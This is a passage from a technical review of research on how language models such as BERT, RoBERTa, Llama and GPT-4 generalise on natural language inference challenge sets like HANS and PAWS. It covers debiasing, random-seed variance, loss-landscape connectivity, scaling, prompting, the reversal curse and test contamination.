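One objection is that these methods require knowing the heuristic in advance. Clark and colleagues say they use prior knowledge in place of test examples, and *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) builds its bias-only models from the misleading features of each test set it examines. This makes a high score less impressive, because someone has in effect told the model which heuristic will fail on the test. Some scores also benefit from the test more directly. Clark and colleagues tuned one of their methods on the test set, and *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* follows earlier work in using HANS to choose among models.

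Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, answered part of this objection by not specifying the heuristic in advance. Instead of designing a bias-only model by hand, they fine-tuned TinyBERT, a pretrained model with 4 million parameters, on MNLI. They expected such a weak model to learn mostly surface rules, and it did. It scored 66.9% on MNLI, 99.8% on HANS's valid pairs and 0.4% on the invalid ones. In 43% of 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence, the hypothesis contained a negation and the model predicted contradiction. In another 43%, word overlap was high and the model predicted entailment.

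*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) takes a similar approach, but its weak model is a full-sized BERT fine-tuned on only 2,000 examples. Sanh and colleagues compare the results of these methods:

| How BERT was fine-tuned on MNLI | MNLI | HANS, valid pairs | HANS, invalid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product of experts, known heuristic (Clark and colleagues) | 83.0% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
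| Product of experts, TinyBERT as weak model | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| TinyBERT method combined with ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |
| Product of experts, BERT trained on 2,000 examples as weak model | 80.7% | 86.1% | 55.2% |

With TinyBERT as the weak model, accuracy on invalid pairs more than doubled without any added data or any description of the overlap heuristic being given to the model. This is good evidence that MNLI and BERT's pretraining together contain more of what HANS requires than ordinary fine-tuning brings out.

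The improvement is smaller than the last column suggests, because part of it comes from BERT answering "entailment" less often for valid and invalid pairs alike. After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT gave that answer to 98% of the valid pairs and 73% of the invalid ones, a difference of 25 points. With TinyBERT as the weak model, the figures were 81% and 44%, a difference of 37 or 38 points. BERT was better at telling valid pairs from invalid ones, but still far from reliable.

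The methods also depend on the counterexamples already in the data. They make better use of rare ones but can't replace them. Clark and colleagues note that reweighting needs at least a few examples that the bias-only model can't explain. Sanh and colleagues saw the same dependence when they added an artificial cue to MNLI that gave away the label. As the cue became almost perfectly reliable, their method began to fail because too few exceptions remained to learn from.

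A model can score better on HANS because it relies less on word overlap, yet represent word overlap more clearly than before. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) trained probes on models after debiasing and found that the more a method debiased a model, the more information about the bias the model's representations contained.

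## Why do copies of one pretrained model generalise differently after fine-tuning?

When researchers fine-tune BERT, they usually randomise the starting weights of the new classifier and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines both. If BERT's failures on HANS followed directly from its pretraining text or from the contents of MNLI, changing the seed should have little effect on them.

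McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes over the same sentence pairs.

### One hundred runs

The runs behaved very similarly on ordinary MNLI pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Of the 9,815 test pairs, there were 6,526 that every one of the 100 runs got right and 526 that every run got wrong. Some of those 526 have doubtful labels or require knowledge of the world, but in others the premise and hypothesis share many words even though the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. In one of these, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses.

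On HANS, the runs were fairly consistent on five of the six parts of the test, but not on the invalid pairs for lexical overlap. Accuracy on those ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The ranges for invalid pairs were much narrower for the subsequence heuristic (1% to 14%) and the constituent heuristic (3% to 24%), where every run did badly. The next table gives results for some of the invalid constructions:

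| Premise and hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
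| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. / The scientist shouted. | 0% | 35% | 12% | 7 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. / The doctors resigned. | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 |
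| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. / The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 |

Chance could therefore explain most of the gap on swapped subjects and objects between the original HANS experiment and Chien and Kalita's. But their 73% is above the best of the 100 runs, so the two teams' training methods probably differed in some other way too.

### What the shared pretraining rules out

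One run got no swapped pairs right and another got 66%. Exposure during pretraining, missing knowledge and the contents of MNLI can't explain the difference, because all three were the same for both runs.

Accuracy on the valid lexical overlap pairs stayed between 93% and 98% in every run, so the best run can't have scored higher on invalid pairs just by answering "non-entailment" more often regardless of the pair. The worst run on invalid pairs answered "entailment" to 95% of them and to at most 98% of the valid ones, so it hardly distinguished the two. The best run answered "entailment" to 45% of the invalid pairs and at least 93% of the valid ones, so it must have learned something useful about how the words were arranged. This supports the Missed Connection Hypothesis for these constructions, because the pretrained weights and MNLI were enough to learn a better rule, though most runs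 didn't learn it.

Every run failed on the passives and the last two rows of the table, so the cause must be something the runs had in common, such as the pretrained weights, the design of the network or MNLI. The experiment varied none of these, so it can't show which was responsible. It also can't rule out insufficient exposure to these constructions, although passives and clauses with *or* are common in ordinary text.

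### Many solutions that fit equally well

Training is like moving over a landscape in which each point is a setting of the network's weights and its height is the loss. Training moves downhill until it reaches a low point, or local minimum. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this landscape has many minima, and that a weak inductive bias does not favour any one of them over the others. The starting weights and the order of the examples then determine which one a run reaches.

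This fits the earlier estimate that learning the correct rule for overlap pairs would lower MNLI's average loss by only about 0.002. Two runs can treat these pairs very differently and still have almost the same loss. The problem also occurs without pretraining. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which 50 networks trained on an artificial symbol-replacement task all scored above 99% on familiar kinds of input, but their scores on one unfamiliar kind ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%.

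They propose two remedies. One is to use models with stronger inductive biases, which would favour some minima over others. The other is to train on data that represent more linguistic phenomena, so that fewer minima ignore them. They also note that people tend to learn similar rules of grammar despite hearing very different sentences as children.

Min and colleagues' swapped sentences are a small test of the second remedy. Across the 100 runs, accuracy on invalid overlap pairs has a standard deviation of 12 points. If accuracy varied as much after Min and colleagues added the swapped pairs, their average over 15 runs would have a standard error of 12 / √15 ≈ 3 points. The rise from 28% to 46% with 101 added pairs is much too large to be explained by differences between random seeds.

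### Straight lines between models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used the same 100 models to study the landscape itself. If two models have weights θ_A and θ_B, one can mix them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

Setting α to 0.5 averages the two models' weights. The models are linearly connected if the loss doesn't rise as α moves from 0 to 1. Studies of image classifiers had found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are generally linearly connected, which suggests that they all end up in one valley, or basin, of the loss surface.

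To measure how far two models depart from this, the researchers define the height of a barrier as the largest value, over all α, of

*L*(θ_α) − [α*L*(θ_A) + (1 − α)*L*(θ_B)],

where *L* is the loss. If both models have a loss of 0.40 and their average has 0.55, the barrier there is 0.15. This can miss a bump in the middle of a line. Suppose the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.30, rises to 0.38, falls back to 0.30 and ends at 0.40. No point is higher than the ends, but there is a bump of 0.08 between the two dips. The researchers therefore use the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line.

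They measured the loss on MNLI pairs, without using HANS. The five models that did best on HANS's invalid lexical overlap pairs were well connected to each other, and so were the five that did worst, but there were barriers between the two groups. Grouping all 100 models by their convexity gaps gave two clusters:

| Cluster | Models | MNLI | Invalid lexical overlap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
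| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The models' positions on the landscape therefore partly predict how they generalise. But Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster "generalizing" only in a relative sense, since its average model still gets 70% of these pairs wrong. Scores also vary almost as much within that cluster as among all 100 models, with a standard deviation of 11 points. These figures imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in scores. A model's exact position relative to the two clusters predicts its score better.

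Juneja and colleagues argue that the clusters don't simply separate slightly better models from slightly worse ones, because the clusters differ more clearly on HANS than on MNLI. They interpret the larger cluster as using sentence structure and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered collection of words. They base this partly on the finding that models in the smaller cluster tend to do better on the invalid pairs for the constituent heuristic. That is puzzling, since a model that ignored word order should wrongly accept those pairs too.

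Results for paraphrases are weaker. Models fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs also formed two clusters, but the clusters had similar average F1 scores on PAWS (43.6 and 42.4). The researchers acknowledge that the clusters may differ in something other than resistance to PAWS's word swaps.

During training, the Quora models near the boundary between the clusters tended to drift towards the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Longer fine-tuning may therefore not fix a model that has learned a poor rule.

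However, the barriers exist only along straight lines. The researchers easily found curved paths between the two clusters on which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, and models along these paths did poorly on HANS. So many solutions fit MNLI well but rely on overlap. Fine-tuning still reached the larger cluster in 88 of 100 runs, which suggests that it is more likely to reach some minima than others.

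Two further experiments show that separate clusters aren't necessary for failure. RoBERTa showed no clear clusters and did better on HANS. The clusters also largely disappeared when the researchers trained BERT's classifier before the rest of the network, the method Kumar and colleagues proposed to prevent feature distortion. But scores on invalid overlap pairs changed only slightly, which is some evidence that distortion is not the main reason BERT fails on them.

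### Where the copies differ

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) looked for the layers in which copies that generalise well differ from copies that generalise badly. It used model stitching, which feeds the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers. If the combined model still works, the two models represent information in compatible ways at the point where they are joined.

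They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on invalid overlap pairs, stitched them together two at a time and tested the results on MNLI. Joining two good models or two bad ones barely reduced accuracy at any layer. Joining a good model to a bad one also reduced accuracy only slightly if the join came early, but accuracy dropped significantly when more than about three-quarters of the layers came from the first model. This means the good and bad models differ mostly in the last three of BERT's 12 layers.

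Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build generally useful features in their early layers and come to rely on either overlap or syntax only in later ones. The similarity in early layers is unsurprising, because all the models began with the same weights and Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes the lower layers. The experiment measured accuracy on MNLI, so it shows where the two groups become incompatible but not how either group handles a HANS pair. Still, it fits the view that the copies share much the same linguistic information but use it differently.

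### Real differences or test-set noise?

Some variation between runs is just noise from having a limited number of test questions. Let *vᵢ* be the variance, across runs, of whether a model gets example *i* right, and let cov(*i*, *j*) measure how far runs that get *i* right also tend to get *j* right. For a test with *n* examples,

variance of accuracy = (1/*n*²) Σ *vᵢ* + (2/*n*²) Σ cov(*i*, *j*),

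where the second sum covers each pair of examples once. If errors on different examples are independent, the second term is zero and the first shrinks as the test gets larger. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proves that the second term, multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1), is an unbiased estimate of how much models would differ on an unlimited supply of similar examples.

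By this measure, many apparent differences between runs are not real. Jordan fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The smaller BERT's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the real differences was only 0.21. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences can also be much larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In a similar experiment with 1,000 image classifiers, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches, which were unlike the training images.

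The same reasoning applies to HANS, which Jordan didn't test. Mean accuracy was 19% on the 1,000 HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be at most √(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000), or about 1.2 points, but the observed standard deviation was 17 points.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, calculated both terms for the smaller BERT, using ten runs. The table gives their square roots in percentage points. EQUATE is another NLI test set, with some pairs from natural sources and others that its designers constructed:

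| Test set | Total | Independent errors | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS, all pairs | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| EQUATE, natural pairs | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, constructed pairs | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

Nearly all the variation between runs on HANS arises because each run tends to get whole groups of examples right or wrong together. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the templates, which produce many similar sentences. The runs do differ, but 1,000 pairs from one template are more like one repeated question than 1,000 separate ones. A large gap between two models on examples with swapped subjects and objects is therefore good evidence that they treat those template sentences differently, but weaker evidence about how they would treat ordinary text.

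After adjustment for test-set size, scores varied about 11 times as much on HANS as on MNLI for the smaller BERT and 10 times as much for the larger RoBERTa. For ESIM, an older network without such pretraining, scores varied slightly less on HANS than on MNLI, probably because ESIM follows the overlap heuristic almost every time. If so, pretraining enables a model to learn better rules but does not ensure that it learns them during fine-tuning.

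Choosing the best checkpoint from each run doesn't remove the variation between runs. Using most of HANS to decide when to stop training raised BERT's average accuracy on the rest from 61.6% to 64.3%, but only reduced the standard deviation from 1.57 to 1.51. The researchers recommend reporting several runs and both parts of the variance. The changes to the loss described earlier improved overall HANS accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points. Two ordinary runs can easily differ by 1.4 points, so a gain that small means little unless it is an average over many runs.

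### Seeds in larger models

Fine-tuning a large model 100 times takes a lot of compute, and recent studies usually compare only a few runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports significant variation in both the overall scores and the individual answers of fine-tuned large language models. The study used the standard benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE, so its results don't show whether the variation is greater on unfamiliar inputs.

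*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) is closer to the HANS experiment because its test data is of a different kind from its fine-tuning data. The study fine-tuned each model five times on each dataset and measured harmful behaviour on a safety benchmark. A small Llama model trained on one instruction dataset scored from 0.73 to 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. However, fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful, so the seed affected the size of the change but not its direction.

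*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) investigates where language models get cognitive biases like those found in people. It fine-tunes each model with three different seeds to separate the effect of chance from that of the training data, and traces the biases mainly to pretraining. A tendency that appears with every seed, like the models' behaviour on passives in HANS, must come from something the runs share.

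## Do larger models, more text or prompting remove the failures?

All 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT failed on passives, but they all had the same size and pretraining. A larger model, or one pretrained on more text, might have done better. Researchers have also tried prompting, which means giving a large language model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it.

### Natural changes of topic and style

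In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen models on seven datasets where the test text differs from the training text in ways that might occur in practice. The table gives some of their results, with the score on familiar text followed by the score on new text. The sentence similarity scores are correlations with the correct ratings, multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

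| Task and change of text | LSTM | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, photo captions to video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Sentence similarity, headlines to other news text | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Film reviews, long amateur ones to short expert ones | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
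| MNLI, telephone calls to letters | not reported | 81.4 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 89.6 → 90.0 |

The pretrained models' scores dropped far less than the LSTM's from one kind of text to the other. The larger BERT usually scored higher than the smaller one on both kinds, but its drop was no smaller, so Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't make a model more robust. They credit RoBERTa's better results partly to its larger and more diverse pretraining text.

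The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Some of the older models used GloVe word vectors, which were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for BERT, and they still did much worse. More text didn't help with everything, either. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT, but it did worse in a test that used the confidence of film-review models to detect unfamiliar kinds of text. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar text, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 43% of ordinary reviews, compared with 30.5% for the larger version of BERT.

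These results are compatible with failure on HANS because these changes, like the new genres in MNLI's own test, leave most surface cues in place. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, was trained on reviews of Chinese restaurants. It scored 82.2% on other reviews of Chinese restaurants and 84.6% on reviews of Italian ones, presumably because people use much the same words to praise or criticise both kinds of food. If a model can pass a test without using word order, we can't use the test to tell whether BERT uses it.

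### What helped on HANS and what didn't

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, tried five ways of getting models fine-tuned on MNLI to do better on HANS. Increasing the size of the model was the most successful. They ran these experiments with two training programs, one from a widely used software library and one of their own:

| Model | Parameters | MNLI, library program | HANS, library program | HANS, own program |
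|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 64.5% | 50.0% | 50% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 79.6% | 51.0% | 52% |
| BERT-base (the smaller BERT) | 110 million | 83.7% | 54.0% | 69% |
| BERT-large (the larger BERT) | 340 million | 85.9% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.3% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83.1% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

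Increasing model size from 4 million to 42 million parameters made almost no difference on HANS, although it added 15 points on MNLI. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in several layers, did much better than BERT-medium despite having about a quarter as many parameters. Parameter count is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will generalise.

The two programs gave BERT-base almost the same MNLI accuracy but differed by 15 points on HANS. The higher figure is an average over 16 runs, so a lucky seed doesn't explain the gap. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that batch size may be why their program also varied more from run to run. Small differences between HANS scores from different papers therefore mean very little.

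Experiments with adapters are evidence against the idea that BERT fails mainly because fine-tuning damages its pretrained weights. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into a network whose pretrained weights stay fixed, so they should help if this damage is the main cause. But BERT-base with adapters scored 51.0% on HANS, BERT-large 57.2% and RoBERTa-large 75.9%, all below ordinary fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single run.

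Another attempt encoded the premise and the hypothesis separately, in the hope of making the model compare them more abstractly. No version scored above 53% on HANS. RoBERTa-large did well on both tests after training on a selected subset of about a quarter of MNLI, but it lost its accuracy on HANS when the researchers added another 13%. They found no such subset for BERT-base.

They also found that a model can retain a bias that its test scores don't reveal. They took MNLI pairs on which BERT-base had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. This reduces word overlap, so a model using the overlap heuristic should answer "entailment" less often. Instead, accuracy rose by 18 points on entailed pairs and fell by 29 points on contradictions. BERT seems to default to "entailment" when the words are corrupted.

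### Fine-tuning models with billions of parameters

In a broader study, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected 101 combinations of training and test data from papers published between 2020 and 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on this data. In 14 combinations, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that researchers stop using these 14 combinations to study robustness.

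Some challenge sets remained hard. The next table gives the best score on each test by any model that reached at least 85% on ordinary examples:

| Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Glockner's word-replacement test | 97.9% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% |
| Quora part of PAWS | 50.9% |

If the HANS figures cover equal numbers of valid and invalid pairs, a model that accepted every valid pair and scored 70% overall would be right on only about 40% of the invalid ones. On PAWS, even the best model did worse than a model that always answers "not a paraphrase".

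Gupta and colleagues also gave models fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs simple tests of basic skills, such as handling negation. Every model scored above 89% on ordinary Quora pairs, but one scored only 51% on the simple tests. Larger models generally did better, though the gains levelled off, and accuracy on several tests fell by 10% from one model size to the next. Different training data helped more with HANS. An 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset, showed no large drop on any part of HANS.

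Results on PAWS also depend heavily on the training data. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) compares four small multilingual encoders, including the recent mmBERT-small, on a version of PAWS in seven languages. After fine-tuning on English PAWS pairs, the models scored between 91.6% and 95.1% in English. A small model can therefore do well on PAWS when its fine-tuning data require attention to word order, while models with billions of parameters fail without such data. The skill carried over only partly to languages without fine-tuning examples, with scores between 72.5% and 79.2% in Japanese and between 68.2% and 73.9% in Korean.

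More recent language models still show the old pattern on HANS after fine-tuning. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which have 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a small part of MNLI:

| Model | Fine-tuning method | MNLI | HANS, valid pairs | HANS, invalid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
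| Llama 3.1 | Ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | With a written principle | 91.7% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | With contrasting principles | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | With a written principle | 92.8% | 99.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | With contrasting principles | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

These models are more than 60 times the size of the smaller BERT, and they clearly do better than its average of 12% on invalid pairs in the original HANS experiment. But their overall HANS scores of about 70% and 72% are lower than the 77% that Tu and colleagues reported for the larger RoBERTa after training on all of MNLI. The lower scores fit Tu and colleagues' view that models learn to resist the heuristic from counterexamples, since a small part of MNLI contains few of them, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle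 the point.

The last method in the table tests whether it helps to describe the right way to do the task in words. Gao and colleagues train the model on each example alone, then after a sound principle, and then after a misleading one. The loss is

*L* = *L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋),

where *L*₀, *L*₊ and *L*₋ are the losses on the three versions, and λ and γ set the strength of the two additions. Training therefore makes the correct answer more likely after the sound principle and less likely after the misleading one. The model sees neither principle when tested.

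This worked very well on an artificial task in which two rules fit all the training data. For example, the answer for the inputs 5 and 9 was 7, which is both the first number plus 2 and the second minus 2. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 followed the first rule on 65% of test questions and the second on 35%. With contrasting principles, it followed whichever rule the researchers described at least 96% of the time. The gain on HANS was much smaller, which suggests that it is easier to make a model follow one of two arithmetic rules than to stop it using a heuristic that works on MNLI.

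### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A prompted model hasn't trained on MNLI for the occasion, so it has had less opportunity to learn MNLI's heuristics. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave eight language models the HANS pairs with several kinds of prompt. Some prompts contained only instructions, and others added three examples from MNLI. A third kind asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Each cell gives accuracy on valid pairs, then on invalid ones:

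| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion), instructions | 66.9% / 40.7% | 61.6% / 53.8% | 77.8% / 34.9% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion), three examples | 100% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 3.1% | 99.6% / 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5, instructions | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 93.3% / 38.7% | 91.3% / 23.3% | 96.7% / 9.3% |
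| GPT-4, instructions | 96.7% / 100% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 96.7% / 99.3% | 91.3% / 71.3% | 94.0% / 92.0% |
| GPT-4, instructions and reasoning | 94.0% / 100% | 98.0% / 61.3% | 96.0% / 94.0% |

When given only instructions, GPT-4 got every invalid lexical overlap pair right, including the passives on which all 100 copies of BERT failed. GPT-4's remaining errors were mostly on the subsequence pairs. Garden-path sentences may account for many of those subsequence errors, but the published scores are not broken down by template.

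With instructions alone, Llama 2 hardly distinguished valid from invalid lexical overlap pairs, answering "entailment" to 67% of the valid ones and 59% of the invalid ones. Adding three MNLI examples mainly made it give that answer more often. The resulting scores look just like BERT's after fine-tuning, but they don't show that the examples taught Llama 2 the overlap heuristic. GPT-3.5 did get worse at distinguishing the pairs when given the examples, as the gap between its two rates fell from 53 points to 32.

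Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts when prompted without step-by-step reasoning. The three sizes of Llama 2 support this when the prompt contains examples, since accuracy on invalid lexical overlap pairs fell from 75% to 49% to 4% as the models grew. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, is an exception. Size seems to matter less here than how well a model can do the task.

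Written reasoning often helped, but it can also lead a model to the heuristic's answer. Given the premise *The manager near the professor recommended the bankers* and the hypothesis *The professor recommended the bankers*, Gemini-Pro described the two sentences as syntactically identical and wrongly concluded that the first entailed the second.

The evidence that models rely on word overlap is weaker for more natural text. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models usually did better on inference pairs containing metaphors than on paraphrased versions with less word overlap. But paraphrasing changes more than overlap, so this comparison doesn't show that the lower overlap caused the difference.

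Comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning are often unfair because the prompted model is much larger. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods using the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples. On challenge sets, the two methods generalised about equally well, and the results of both varied a great deal. Much of prompting's apparent advantage may therefore come from the use of larger models.

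In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models invented facts that they could not have met in pretraining, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They then asked questions that required the models to reverse a stated relation or combine several facts. Overall, models generalised more flexibly from facts in the prompt. Generalisation from fine-tuning improved when the researchers first had a model draw inferences from the facts in a prompt and then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data.

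### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described the best-known failure of this kind in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented statements such as *Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies*. The models then failed to answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, and larger models had the same problem.

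The training objective helps explain this. A model trained to predict the next word in "*A* is *B*" learns to raise *p*(*B* | *A*), the probability of *B* after *A*, but the sentence doesn't directly train *p*(*A* | *B*). A person who understood the sentence could recall the fact in either direction, but the model can reduce its loss by learning only one.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This result is harder to interpret, since people presumably write about Tom Cruise's mother mostly when writing about him. But the failure also occurs with invented names, where the researchers controlled exactly what the model read.

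The reversal curse challenges the exposure argument differently from HANS. A model that fails on HANS may represent the relevant structure without using it, whereas a model with the reversal curse has trained on the fact but can retrieve it in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues note that models can work out the reverse when the statement is in the prompt, so they don't lack the ability to reverse a relation. Lampinen and colleagues add that fine-tuned models can sometimes answer reversed questions when the fact belongs to a larger structure of related knowledge.

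### Were the tests in the pretraining text?

MNLI, HANS and PAWS have been public for years, and language models train on huge amounts of web text, so a model might do well on them because it has seen the answers. Yuan and colleagues took their pairs from the public version of HANS, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4 had trained on it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, investigated this problem for MNLI. They removed all the nouns from the test pairs, which turns *The doctor near the actor danced* into *The near the danced*, and measured how much of its performance each model kept. If a model's accuracy is *s* before the change and *s*′ after it, and guessing would score *c*, the share it keeps is

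*R* = 100 × (*s*′ − *c*) / (*s* − *c*).

Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 88.9% on the original MNLI pairs and kept 63% of its advantage over guessing, which means it still got about 68% right without any nouns. The researchers repeated the test on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models:

| Model | MNLI | Kept without nouns | ANLI | Kept without nouns |
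|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every model in the table except Grok 4.7 kept at least about twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI. Either the models had memorised MNLI, or MNLI contains cues that don't depend on the nouns, such as the word *never* in contradictions.

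The evidence favours cues over memorisation. OLMo's developers publish its pretraining text, so the researchers could search an earlier edition of it for 13-word sequences from the tests. They found premises from 21% of MNLI's pairs and from 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first round, the opposite of what memorisation would predict. They found only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses in either dataset. They also made 80 comparisons between pairs whose premises were in the text and pairs whose premises weren't. Only 7 showed a reliable difference, when about 4 would be expected by chance, and those differences went in both directions.

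To rule out memorisation completely, the researchers built 368 new pairs, most with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for 316 of them, some in MNLI's style and others without its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like *not*, all seven models they tested this way kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. Models can therefore exploit MNLI's cues on pairs they have never seen.

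But the same models scored between 93% and 98% on the complete pairs without those cues, so models that can use a shortcut can also draw the right inference without it. The new pairs were fairly easy, and most had only one human label, so these scores don't show that the models can handle difficult structures. The experiment also didn't include HANS, so it can't show whether memorisation contributed to GPT-4's success there.

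Pretraining text can also cause errors when it doesn't contain the test. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5, PaLM and LLaMA tended to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis was a statement that had probably appeared in their pretraining text, whatever the premise was. A model with this bias might answer that *Marie Curie bought a laboratory* entails *Marie Curie discovered radium*, because the second sentence states a well-known fact.

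The second bias was towards answering "entailment" when the verb or phrase in the hypothesis was more common than the one in the premise. This often gives the right answer, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and *she sprinted* does entail *she ran*. But accuracy was significantly lower on pairs that went against either bias. Unlike the overlap heuristic, both biases came from pretraining, so more text could strengthen them.

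### Fewer failures or rarer ones?

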